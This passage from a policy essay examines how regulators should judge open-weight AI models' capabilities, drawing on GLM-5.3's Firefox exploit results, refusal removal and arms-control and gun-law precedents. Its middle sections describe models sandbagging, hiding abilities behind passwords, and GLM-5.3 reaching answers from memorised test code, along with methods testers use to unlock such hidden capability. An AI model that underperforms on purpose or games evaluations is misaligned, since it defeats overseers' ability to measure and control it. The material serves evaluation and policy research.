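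Training methods improve too, and Z.ai's models show how much difference that can make. In August 2026, about two months after releasing GLM-5.2, the company announced GLM-5.3. The research firm SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai as saying that the new model has the same base as the old one and that every gain came from post-training. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning real software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests practical computing tasks, the score rose from 4.6 to 28.3.

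Testers trying to discover in June how much GLM-5.2 could still improve would have had to match the training that Z.ai did next. Most outsiders lacked the training systems and data to do so. Still, the episode weakens one of the explanations in the gpt-oss study. Wallace and colleagues thought it unsurprising that extra hacking practice had barely helped an already extensively trained model. GLM-5.2 was also a finished model, yet a larger and more varied set of training tasks more than doubled what its base could do on ExploitBench. One team's failure to improve a model is therefore poor evidence that the model has reached its limit.

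Testing an open-weight model alone also doesn't measure what an attacker could do by using it with another model. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes an attacker who has both a weaker open-weight model without safeguards and a stronger closed model with them. The attacker could give the closed model the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task and give the open model the parts the closed one would refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions another combination, in which attackers study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

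Some parties will also have more money than the attacker in the test. METR noted that OpenAI had not asked it to consider such cases. One of METR's examples was a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might intend no harm, but its model would give everyone else a better starting point than the one OpenAI tested.

### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox fixes

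An experiment by the research institute Epoch AI shows how much can depend on the set-up around a model. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before they send the update to users. An attacker who reads the code can work out what the flaw was and attack users who haven't received the update. This used to take a lot of time and expertise, or access to a restricted model.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public when each new version of the Firefox browser came out. The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files from the user's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computation. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each, and the fastest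 took 12. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

The weights were already public when these versions came out. Z.ai had announced the model on 14 August and planned to publish the weights about two weeks later. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) says that by 1 October Anthropic had altered a copy to weaken its refusals and reported that it still performed most normal tasks. Ament and colleagues, however, used GLM-5.3 without downloading or altering it. They paid for access through services run by Z.ai and other companies, and presented the work as a security exercise. The model never refused, and no provider's safeguards intervened. Their result therefore shows what the published model can do with a good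 set-up around it, which is only a lower bound on what a modified copy could do.

No pre-release test could have used these fixes, because Mozilla had not published them yet. Testers could have used older ones, but they would still have had to build a suitable set-up. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. The $1,000 per attack excludes that preparation, so it understates what a first attacker would have to spend. Someone who copied a working set-up could avoid most of the expense, though. The researchers also spent around $100,000 on Chrome, and every attack failed. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from GLM-5.3, since better instructions might have succeeded.

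### Whether the test assumes too strong an attacker

Critics of worst-case testing can argue that a model might be a poor candidate for restriction if only a leading laboratory could make it dangerous, and hardly any real attacker has OpenAI's resources. Wallace and colleagues used the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, along with data that experts had helped to write. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated attackers remain a concern.

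This point has considerable merit in biology. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, describes extracting information from a model as one small step towards an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. There is also little evidence that terrorists are using models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* covers a study of more than 130 models by the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, which found no sign that terrorists or extremist groups were using them, apart from one extremist chatbot.

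These are reasons to think an attack is unlikely, and a regulator can account for them when setting a capability threshold. They are weaker reasons for using a less skilled tester. If the threshold already reflects the difficulty of laboratory work, using a less skilled tester counts that difficulty twice.

The gpt-oss study also suggests that the attacker's skill mattered less than one might expect. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. Removing refusals costs little, and gpt-oss could already use a browser when OpenAI published it, so a much poorer attacker could probably have got much of the same gain. Not every attacker has to remove the refusals themselves, either. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 collections of files on Hugging Face with models advertised as uncensored or without safeguards.

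The reply is weakest for hacking, where the model can do much of the skilled work and the attack needs no laboratory. Kumari reports that Anthropic used a smaller version of GLM-5.3 and public information about known flaws to build a working attack on Chrome, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computation. Anthropic sells competing closed models, but real attacks also provide evidence. In late August 2026 a single operator used a cheap open-weight model to direct several hundred AI agents against print-management servers. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that the security company GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. In November Google reported an automated system that compared old and new versions of website software and attacked sites that had not installed the fixes. The system used several models,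 some of them running on the operator's own computers, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.

Neither account says the attackers had retrained a model, but both show that one person can already do serious damage with published models. Causing harm therefore depends less on having a laboratory's resources.

Test scores can also be too high because the model remembers test material from its training. Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, ran the released GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the company's strongest result for an open-weight model. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws planted in public code, and it had often memorised the original code during training. These memories contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according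 to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A high score on familiar code may not carry over to code the model has never seen. The gpt-oss study's test on unpublished laboratory procedures avoids this problem because experts wrote the questions from their own work.

The dispute over the attacker is easier to manage if developers specify which attacker they have in mind. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) found that developers often leave this implicit or describe it inconsistently. Zhang proposes that, before testing, they state the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and infrastructure, money, and available time.

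A developer could then report scores for several attackers instead of one. OpenAI's study partly does this by giving results for the published model, a version without refusals, and the fully trained versions. If the cost of producing each version were added, a regulator could see how much of a model's worst-case capability an amateur could obtain and how much would take a million dollars.

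## How do other rules count capabilities that are hidden or quickly recovered?

Even with a score for each kind of attacker, a regulator must decide which score to compare with the limit. Other rule-makers have faced similar decisions. Arms-control negotiators had to agree on whether a warhead in storage counts the same as one on a missile, and American courts have had to decide whether a box of parts counts as a gun. AI companies face the problem with closed models too, because a model may be able to do more than its tests show.

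### Latent, recoverable and addable capabilities

A latent capability can be brought out by the right request or setting alone, while a recoverable one takes a little work to restore. An addable capability is one the model lacks, so someone modifying the model would have to teach it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses translation to distinguish bringing out an ability from supplying it. A model that translates French words correctly when prompted to imitate a professional translator already had the ability, whereas a prompt containing a French–English dictionary supplies it. An ability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know any prompt that brings it out.

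On this division, the Llama models that answered weapons questions once their refusals were removed showed a latent capability. Models treated with the unlearning method RMU had a recoverable one, and for a model trained without any text on virology, the capability would be addable. But Greenblatt and colleagues point out that when fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training, it is not always clear whether the fine-tuning restored an old ability or taught it again. They therefore built models whose hidden abilities they knew in advance.

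### Hidden abilities in closed models

The researchers trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on one good example often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one set of problems also unlocked the ability to solve others, including some locked with different passwords. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning often worked. Fine-tuning on examples may fail if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of its testers, since they could not write the examples.

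A dishonest developer could use such a lock to deceive a regulator, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. Researchers also worry about "sandbagging", in which a model strategically does worse on a test than it could. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from safety refusals. Testers can usually recognize a refusal, but they may mistake a sandbagged answer for an ordinary error.

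Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well people can distinguish a model that hides a capability from one that lacks it. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A separate team of evaluators spent up to 160 hours of work on prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, and judged only one of the five correctly. They also suspected a small, ordinary model that the first team had padded to look bigger. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they judged two correctly.

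Training on a single correct answer nevertheless brought out the full ability of both underperforming models, although the researchers confirmed this for one of them only after the game. Harmless models sometimes improved as well, by 10 percentage points in two cases, which is a serious fault in a method for catching deceptive models. It matters less to a regulator who only wants to check a model against a capability threshold, because the regulator can record the higher score whatever caused the improvement.

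The higher score can overstate a model's hidden capability, though. One underperforming model gained about 35 points on a hacking test after training on one example, but only 13 when it received its password. The training probably added some new capability. This hardly matters for an open-weight model, because an attacker can do the same training. But if customers can't fine-tune a closed model, its score after training may be higher than any of them could get.

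By 2026, researchers could recover much of this hidden ability without any retraining. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, worked on a model's internal state, the list of numbers that it passes from one layer to the next. They compared the states of a model answering honestly with those of the same model underperforming, and found the direction in which the two differed most consistently on average. They then moved the state along that direction to the honest position:

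new state = h − (h · v)v + t\*v

In this formula, h is the old state, v is the direction, h · v is the state's current position along v, and t\* is the honest position. In one small Qwen model, the locked position was −28 and the honest one was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the researchers had moved the state about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero is simpler, but it stopped short of that point and recovered only 26% of the gap.

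Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the full method recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between hidden and honest performance. A direction found with school science questions also brought out hidden answers about hazardous subjects. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports similar success in 28 of 33 runs on three models, with a median recovery of 96%.

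These results are encouraging for testers, but researchers had built the locks themselves. Le and colleagues' method needs a few examples of the model answering honestly, which they could get because they knew how to open the lock. The method failed against circuit breaking, which also disrupted dangerous answers in the data-filtering experiments. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms because of its own goals might be harder to unlock than one trained to respond to a password.

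All these methods also require access to the weights or permission to train the model. The developer of a closed model has both, while outside testers have only what the developer allows. Anyone can try the methods on an open-weight model, so its hidden abilities are available to attackers as well as testers.

### Margins for what testers miss

Companies allow for undiscovered abilities by acting before a measured score reaches the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company, evidently Google DeepMind from its terminology, that sets "alert thresholds" below the level of real concern. The company can lower them or test more often if progress uses up its "safety buffer". The arithmetic might look like this:

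alert level = threshold − expected gain before the next test − ability the testers may have missed

Suppose the threshold is 70, a model gains two points a month, the company tests every three months, and testers may miss five points. The alert level is then 70 − 6 − 5, or 59. A closed model that scores 60 sets off the alert, even though it is ten points below the threshold.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, calls for a similar margin. The margin must allow for abilities that testers failed to draw out, later improvements, and safeguards that stop working. Testers must also match relevant attackers' ability to draw out what a model can do. The chapter requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so two developers could measure the same score and reach different decisions. In the 2025 evaluation, Google DeepMind's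 framework received only half marks for showing that its testers would draw out as much as an attacker could.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026, treats any single round of testing as a lower bound. It requires a new assessment, for example one that includes fine-tuning, when a change such as releasing the weights makes the old one out of date. If a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI would either overcome this or use a conservative upper bound. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of testing is to establish an upper bound. The objection is sound, but upper bounds are hard to establish. A company could assume that a model is as capable as a stronger one it has already tested, though this would restrict some harmless models.

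This kind of precaution can work for a closed model because the developer can act on incomplete evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cited preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the highest threshold for hacking, and said this had made work on containing and monitoring models during training more urgent. For an open-weight model, the margin has to cover every improvement that anyone might make after release. GLM-5.3 gained 30 points on ExploitBench, far more than the 11-point margin in the example.

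### Warheads on missiles and in storage

Nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia counted similar weapons in different ways. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads. It assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and every deployed missile of that type counted as that many toward the limit, even if it carried fewer.

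New START, signed in 2010, allowed 1,550 warheads and counted those actually on deployed missiles. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that "deployed" in such treaties usually means ready to launch. A warhead in a warehouse therefore did not count. The treaty made an exception for bombers, counting each as one warhead because they do not normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime.

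| Weapon | Load in this example | Count under START I | Count under New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident II submarine missile | 4 warheads | 8 | 4 |
| Minuteman III land-based missile | 1 warhead | 3 | 1 |
| B-52 bomber equipped for up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles | None on board | 10 | 1 |

START I's rule is closer to counting a model's worst-case capability, and New START's is closer to counting the model as released. But even START I used negotiated numbers instead of true maximums, as the bomber shows. START I's count was easier to check, because the type of missile determined it. Under New START, inspectors had to visit bases, choose a missile and count its warheads, which had covers over them to hide their design.

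START I also let a country lower the number of warheads counted for a type of missile by removing some of them. If it removed more than two, it had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one. The treaty thus gave more credit for reductions that were harder to reverse. A similar rule for AI would give a developer little credit for training a model to refuse and more for keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

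New START did not count stored warheads. This was less reckless than it may sound, because crews would have had to load them missile by missile, at bases and ports that the other side watched by satellite, and the other side had spare warheads too. According to Baker, the inspection systems of START I and New START had no known major failures. New START expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

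### The time needed for a bomb

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers addressed a capability that Iran did not yet have but could develop. American officials wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, a period known as the breakout time. Before the deal, they estimated that it was two to three months.

The Iran nuclear deal lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb, by limiting things that inspectors could count. It cut Iran's installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104. It capped enrichment at 3.67%, far below the level for a bomb, and the stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. If Iran disputed access to a suspicious site, the matter was to be settled within 24 days, which would have left most of a year for a response.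 The deal could not remove what Iranian engineers knew, and the breakout time fell again after the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran began to exceed the limits.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, applies the same reasoning more widely. In its safeguards glossary, it estimates that a state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but would need 3 to 12 months if it started with low-enriched uranium. The agency therefore aims to detect the diversion of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. A state with bomb-grade metal could still make the components within that month, so it is already close to having a weapon.

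Baker explains that the agency tracks nuclear material because obtaining it is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because it is rare and emits radiation. Users of an open-weight model already have the part that was hardest to make, so the main thing left to track would be the retraining, which may need only one rented machine.

### Chemicals with peaceful uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers substances that also have ordinary industrial uses. It defines toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is also a raw material for plastics. A company may make it in bulk for that purpose, but the government must declare any plant that produces more than 30 tonnes a year. For the most dangerous group of chemicals, which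 includes the nerve agent sarin, each state may hold no more than one tonne in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

The convention also covers weapons that are not yet complete. A binary weapon keeps two less toxic chemicals apart until they mix in flight. The convention counts the key ingredient as part of a chemical weapon, and its definition requires that this ingredient react rapidly with the others. When a state converts an old weapons factory to peaceful use, the factory must be no easier to convert back than any other peaceful plant. This rule resembles the baseline treatment of AI models, in which regulators compare a new model with what is already available.

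Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that dual use is harder to handle in AI because sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. The convention already copes with dual use to some extent, as phosgene shows, but its solution would not transfer well to AI. A hundred tonnes of a chemical can reveal a purpose that a kilogram would not, but an inspector can't infer purpose from the number of copies of a model, since anyone with one copy can make more. Purpose can still be evidence against a particular user, such as someone who fine-tunes a model on instructions for making a pathogen, but it can't settle how to treat a model that millions of people download for different reasons.

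### Parts that make a gun

US firearms law addresses quick conversion most directly. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that will fire a projectile using an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. In 2022 the federal firearms agency issued a rule applying this definition to kits for assembling untraceable "ghost guns". Manufacturers and sellers challenged the rule, but the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025.

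The majority opinion described a kit called "Buy Build Shoot". Someone who had never seen it before made a working gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and online videos. The Court found that the law covers at least some kits and left harder cases for later. "Readily" can also cover much longer work. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), a federal appeals court applied similar wording to a machine gun that would have taken about eight hours to restore in a properly equipped machine shop.

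Time is only one of eight factors in the agency's definition. The others are ease, expertise, equipment, the availability of parts, expense, how much of the item has to change, and whether the work would ruin it. Most have a counterpart in AI. Expertise and equipment correspond to what testers assume an attacker has, and parts correspond to training data. Ruining the item is like retraining a model so crudely that it complies with requests but is useless.

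Gun law also requires the seller to have a licence, mark the weapon with a serial number and check the buyer's background, even though the buyer does the conversion. This is a useful precedent for holding the developer in the earlier example responsible for the score of 75, even though the published model scored only 60. But a gun seller who has met these duties can sell to approved buyers one at a time, whereas a developer who publishes weights can't control who gets a copy.

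### A test based on time

None of these laws uses the following formula. It is a formalisation of what the precedents have in common:

count a capability if: adaptation time < detection time + response time

Adaptation time is how long the conversion takes, and detection time is how long after it starts others notice it. Response time is how long they then need to stop the conversion or make it harmless. If adaptation time is shorter than detection and response time combined, nobody can prevent the capability from appearing, so a rule should treat it as already present.

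The closest idea in the AI literature is in Hickey's *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), which examines the cost of converting civilian AI to military use. Hickey includes speed in that cost because a slower conversion gives other states more opportunity to tell civilian use from military use. The time test also compares that speed with how fast those states can act.

The table's ten-minute figure for removing refusals comes from the Financial Times test of Llama 3.3. The other durations are invented to show how the test works.

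| Case | Adaptation | Detection | Response | Count it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model: a customer searches for a prompt that brings out a hidden ability | 10 days | 2 days | 1 day | No |
| Stored warheads: a state loads enough to change the military balance | 6 months | 1 month | 4 months | No |
| Open-weight model: a person removes its refusals | 10 minutes | Perhaps never | No recall possible | Yes |
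| Open-weight model: a skilled group restores knowledge that the developer filtered out | 1 year | Perhaps never | No recall possible | Yes |

Different timing could reverse the conclusions about both the closed model and the stored warheads. If the customer found the right prompt within an hour, the company would be too late to stop the first misuse, though it could still block the prompt for everyone else. If the other state needed six months to respond instead of four, the stored warheads would count too. So whether a capability counts can depend on how well others can watch and react.

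For the open-weight model, the filtered knowledge counts just as the refusals do, despite the year of work. If nobody can detect or reverse a conversion, the right-hand side of the formula has no limit, so the test counts everything anyone could ever add to the model. That rule would cover almost any model large enough to be worth retraining.

The test becomes useful again if "response" means preparing defences instead of withdrawing the model. If defenders start work on the day of release and need eight months, knowledge that takes a year to restore would arrive too late to do the worst damage, and the regulator could leave it out of the count. If they need a new vaccine that takes three years, the same knowledge would count. Data filtering therefore only needs to hold until the defences are ready.

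### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Each warhead that a state loads onto a missile leaves one fewer in storage, but a modified model can be copied without limit. The adaptation time that matters is therefore how long the first person to share a modified version takes to make it.

The number of possible adapters makes this worse. Suppose 200 groups could make the change, and each has a 1% chance of doing so and publishing the result within a year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With only two parties, as in START I, it would be about 2%. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) similarly argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that treaties become harder to achieve as more countries have to agree.

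Private conversion is also much easier to hide than nuclear programmes, and inspectors have missed even those. Baker recounts that the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on sites that governments declared and repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. The agency later gained wider powers, but it was still looking for uranium, buildings and equipment. Regulators can see modified models on public websites, but they have no obvious way to find one that a group keeps to itself.

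Arms-control treaties also bind the same governments that would carry out the conversion. If Russia loaded extra warheads, it broke the limit and the United States could retaliate. Someone who adapts an open-weight model may live in a different country from the developer and may not have agreed to any limit. A limit on the developer can't deter that person and can only affect what the developer releases, which is closer to how gun law treats the seller of a kit.

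### The case against counting AI like weapons

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole comparison, calling it a category error to apply the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control to a general-purpose technology. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email campaign and help design proteins in a single day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They expect China to sign an agreement and ignore it, and would rather have the United States restrict its rivals' access to chips and other inputs. They disclose that Claude 4.7, an AI model from Anthropic, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument, and that they edited it.

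Fujimoto and Benz support arms control for military AI, but concede that inspectors have no instrument for AI comparable to those used for nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside, by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off. Methods for reading a neural network's internal workings do not yet give results that experts would generally accept.

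The point about inventory is right, but it doesn't show that such a capability should go uncounted. A model that can switch from legal work to fraud without modification has an adaptation time of zero, so the time test would count its ability to commit fraud from the start. The New START method of visiting the owner and counting what is ready for use fails here, but testing the model itself, before anyone has chosen a use for it, doesn't depend on the inventory changing.

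Dodge and Hochberg are also inconsistent about what states can monitor. They say inspections and ceilings cannot work for computing time, weights or talent, yet they favour strict controls on chips and cloud access to them, which would also require tracking who uses how much. Lamberth and Scharre judge control of military AI "difficult but not impossible in all circumstances", and list restrictions on computing hardware as one way to verify it. Baker thinks states could verify rules on large training runs if they first developed inspection methods that protect secrets.

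The chip-inspection proposals concern training that needs thousands of specialised chips. Retraining an open-weight model can cost less than $100 in computation, which is too little for inspections to detect. Monitoring hardware could therefore help enforce a limit on who trains the next large model, but not on what people do with one that is already public.

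## Should the threshold be lower for a model released openly?

Because regulators can do little about a model once it is public, some researchers and developers conclude that the limit should be stricter for open release than for a closed service. With the earlier example's threshold of 70, a regulator might let a company sell access to a closed model that scores 69 but stop it from publishing one that scores 60. Whether that makes sense depends on what the regulator meant the threshold to cover.

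### Why the same ability can carry more risk

A capability threshold stands in for the harm a model could do, and ability is only one of the things that determine that harm. A rough formula separates them:

successful misuses = attempts × share that safeguards miss × chance that a missed attempt succeeds

A model's ability affects the share of unblocked misuse attempts that succeed, but the risk can rise without any change in the model. As an invented example, suppose malicious users try to misuse a closed model 1,000 times a year, the company's safeguards stop 95% of the attempts, and 2% of the rest succeed. That makes one success a year. If the company publishes the weights and nothing stops the attempts, the same 2% success rate leads to 20 successes. If publication also doubles the number of attempts, it leads to 40.

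A developer that keeps its model closed can use several safeguards at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes combining sandboxes, monitoring, controls on the surrounding system, and training that shapes the model's behaviour. If one fails, another may still prevent the harm or alert the company. When a developer publishes the weights, only the training goes with them, and someone who modifies the model can undo much of that training at little expense.

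However, this example assumes that safeguards stop 95% of attempts, and real safeguards may be much worse. When Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 through paid services to attack Firefox, no provider's safeguards intervened. Tse and colleagues, who favour a lower threshold for open models, accept that customers can also override a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning services. If a company's safeguards stop only half of the attempts, publication doubles the number of successes instead of multiplying it by 20. A developer with poor safeguards therefore has a weak case for a higher limit for its closed model.

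Publication also changes who can make the attempts. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools; skilled developers with one machine; professional teams that can fully retrain a model; and well-resourced groups with computing power and data comparable to the original developer's. The operator of a closed service can refuse some of these people, but any of them can download a published model, and a professional team can pass its modified version on to ordinary users. But Tse and colleagues note that the largest models take substantial computation and expertise to run and retrain, which concentrates the added risk among well-resourced groups. There are fewer such groups, and some could get similar abilities elsewhere.

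That barrier is getting lower, at least for running a model. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) promotes it for use on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. Two of these with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the model, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark*. The weights would be 1,632 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so they must be compressed to fit. Seven hosting services offer the model to people without such machines. On the day of the release, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but retraining a model of this size would still take far more than two desktop computers.

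### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can download the same model. Tse and colleagues think this can lower the overall risk, but only if defences improve and spread faster than open models do and faster than attackers get hold of them.

Defenders could get part of this benefit without publication. Meta says in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* that it will consider giving a model with strong hacking skills to software makers, widely used open-source projects and security services. Only the benefit that such a programme couldn't provide should count in favour of open release. Open release does sometimes provide such a benefit, as when Hugging Face needed open-weight models to investigate a break-in because closed models blocked the work. Vetted access to a less restricted closed model might have solved that problem too, but Hugging Face would have had to arrange it before the attack.

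The benefit also differs between fields. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of finding it, while a vaccine can take years. The case for a stricter limit on open release is therefore stronger for biology than for hacking, even though most of the recent evidence of harm comes from hacking.

### A lower limit without a number

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They start from an earlier framework for advanced models in general, which sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. They then use four dimensions to consider how much extra margin an open-weight model needs. The deployment environment is where people run the model and under what oversight. The threat source is who or what might cause harm, including accidents. Enabling capability is what the model can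 do that makes the harm possible, and societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

A model crosses the threshold when its environment, threat sources and capability together exceed what society can absorb. Publishing the weights makes the environment more permissive and adds threat sources, so Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should cross a given threshold at a lower capability at release than a closed one. They don't specify how much lower, and they recommend a holistic judgement without providing a separate test for each dimension.

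The earlier figures show what a number would require. Suppose that every 5 points on the regulator's scale double the chance that a missed attempt succeeds. The reduction that keeps the expected number of successful misuses the same is then:

reduction = 5 × log₂(successes if open ÷ successes if closed)

Both counts are for a model of the same ability. If publication multiplies the successes by 20, the limit falls by about 22 points, from 70 to 48. If it only doubles them, the limit falls by 5 points, to 65. A regulator would have to estimate both the doubling rate and the share of attempts that closed safeguards stop, and developers could dispute either estimate. A vague rule avoids that dispute, but two developers could follow it honestly and choose limits 17 points apart.

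Societal resilience is even harder to write into a rule about publishing weights. Tse and colleagues say the same capability can be above the threshold for one society and below it for another, but a developer can't publish weights only for well-prepared countries. It would have to either judge the release by the least prepared country, which could rule out many models, or accept more risk there than at home.

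They also suggest that developers could raise the limit over time as the community finds and deals with threats. Starting low is sensible because nobody can withdraw an openly released model if the limit proves too high, although a limit that is too low does delay useful models.

### Counting the same danger twice

A regulator can allow for later modification by lowering the limit or by testing a modified model. Suppose the limit is 70 and modification usually adds 15 points. The regulator could lower the limit to 55 and compare the model as released against it, or keep the limit at 70 and compare the model's worst-case capability against it. The model in the earlier example, which scores 60 as released and 75 after modification, is over by 5 points either way. A regulator who did both would count the 15 points twice.

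| Rule | Model scoring 60, or 75 after modification | Model scoring 45, or 60 after modification |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 55 for the published version | Over by 5 | Under by 10 |
| Limit of 70 for the modified version | Over by 5 | Under by 10 |
| Limit of 55 for the modified version | Over by 20 | Over by 5 |

The weaker model stays 10 points below the original limit even at its worst, yet the combined rule stops it.

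Tse and colleagues come close to this mistake. They want developers to assess "the upper envelope of what the weights make possible", meaning what a well-resourced group could get out of a model by fine-tuning it. They then call for a lower threshold, partly because more people can modify an open-weight model. On a charitable reading, the lower threshold applies only to the published version's score and is another way of expressing the worst-case result. But they don't say how much lower it should be, so a developer can't tell whether the reduction already includes the gain from modification.

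A lower threshold for open models can be justified even after a worst-case test, because the test measures a model's ability, not how many people will misuse it unobserved. Suppose the regulator chose 70 on the assumption that a closed developer's filters and monitoring would stop half of all attempts. An open-weight model loses that protection, so its worst-case limit should be 65, using the doubling rate above. Only the weaker model in the table would pass. If the regulator instead chose 70 as the level at which a model without any safeguards becomes dangerous, the threshold already accounts for the lost safeguards, and the only further reduction would be for additional attackers. A rule therefore needs to state which safeguards its threshold assumes.

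A good worst-case test, when developers can run one, is better than lowering the threshold by a fixed amount, because models differ in how much they gain from modification. A limit of 55 on the published version would block a model that scores 60 and reaches only 62 after modification, perhaps because its developer filtered the training data well. It would also allow a model that rises from 50 to 80 after modification.

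Most developers of open-weight models don't run such tests, though, so the lower limit could be the default. A developer that had not tried to modify its model would have to keep the published version under 55, while one that had would have to keep the modified version under the higher limit. This would give developers a reason to test, but also a reason to run a weak test that finds little improvement, so the regulator would have to specify in advance the skill and budget the test assumes an attacker has.

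### What developers' own rules count

Meta uses the same threshold for models it may release openly, but tests them differently. Under the framework it adopted in April 2026, a model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe in one of several scenarios. Meta judges this before adding safeguards, so the threshold doesn't assume any. If it is considering releasing a model openly or letting customers fine-tune it through a service, Meta promises "domain-specific capability training to attempt to upper bound the capabilities of the model".

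In its hacking tests, for example, Meta evaluates a model for internal use in its basic form, adds tools and supporting software for a model it will offer as a service, and also fine-tunes the model if it plans to publish the weights. The threshold is the same in all three cases, so Meta accounts for modification only in the score. A model stays at "moderate or lower" if it solves fewer than 75% of simple challenges within ten attempts in each category. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates it high and runs harder tests. A model that solves 70% with tools and 78% after fine-tuning would pass at this stage as a closed service but would need the harder tests before open release.

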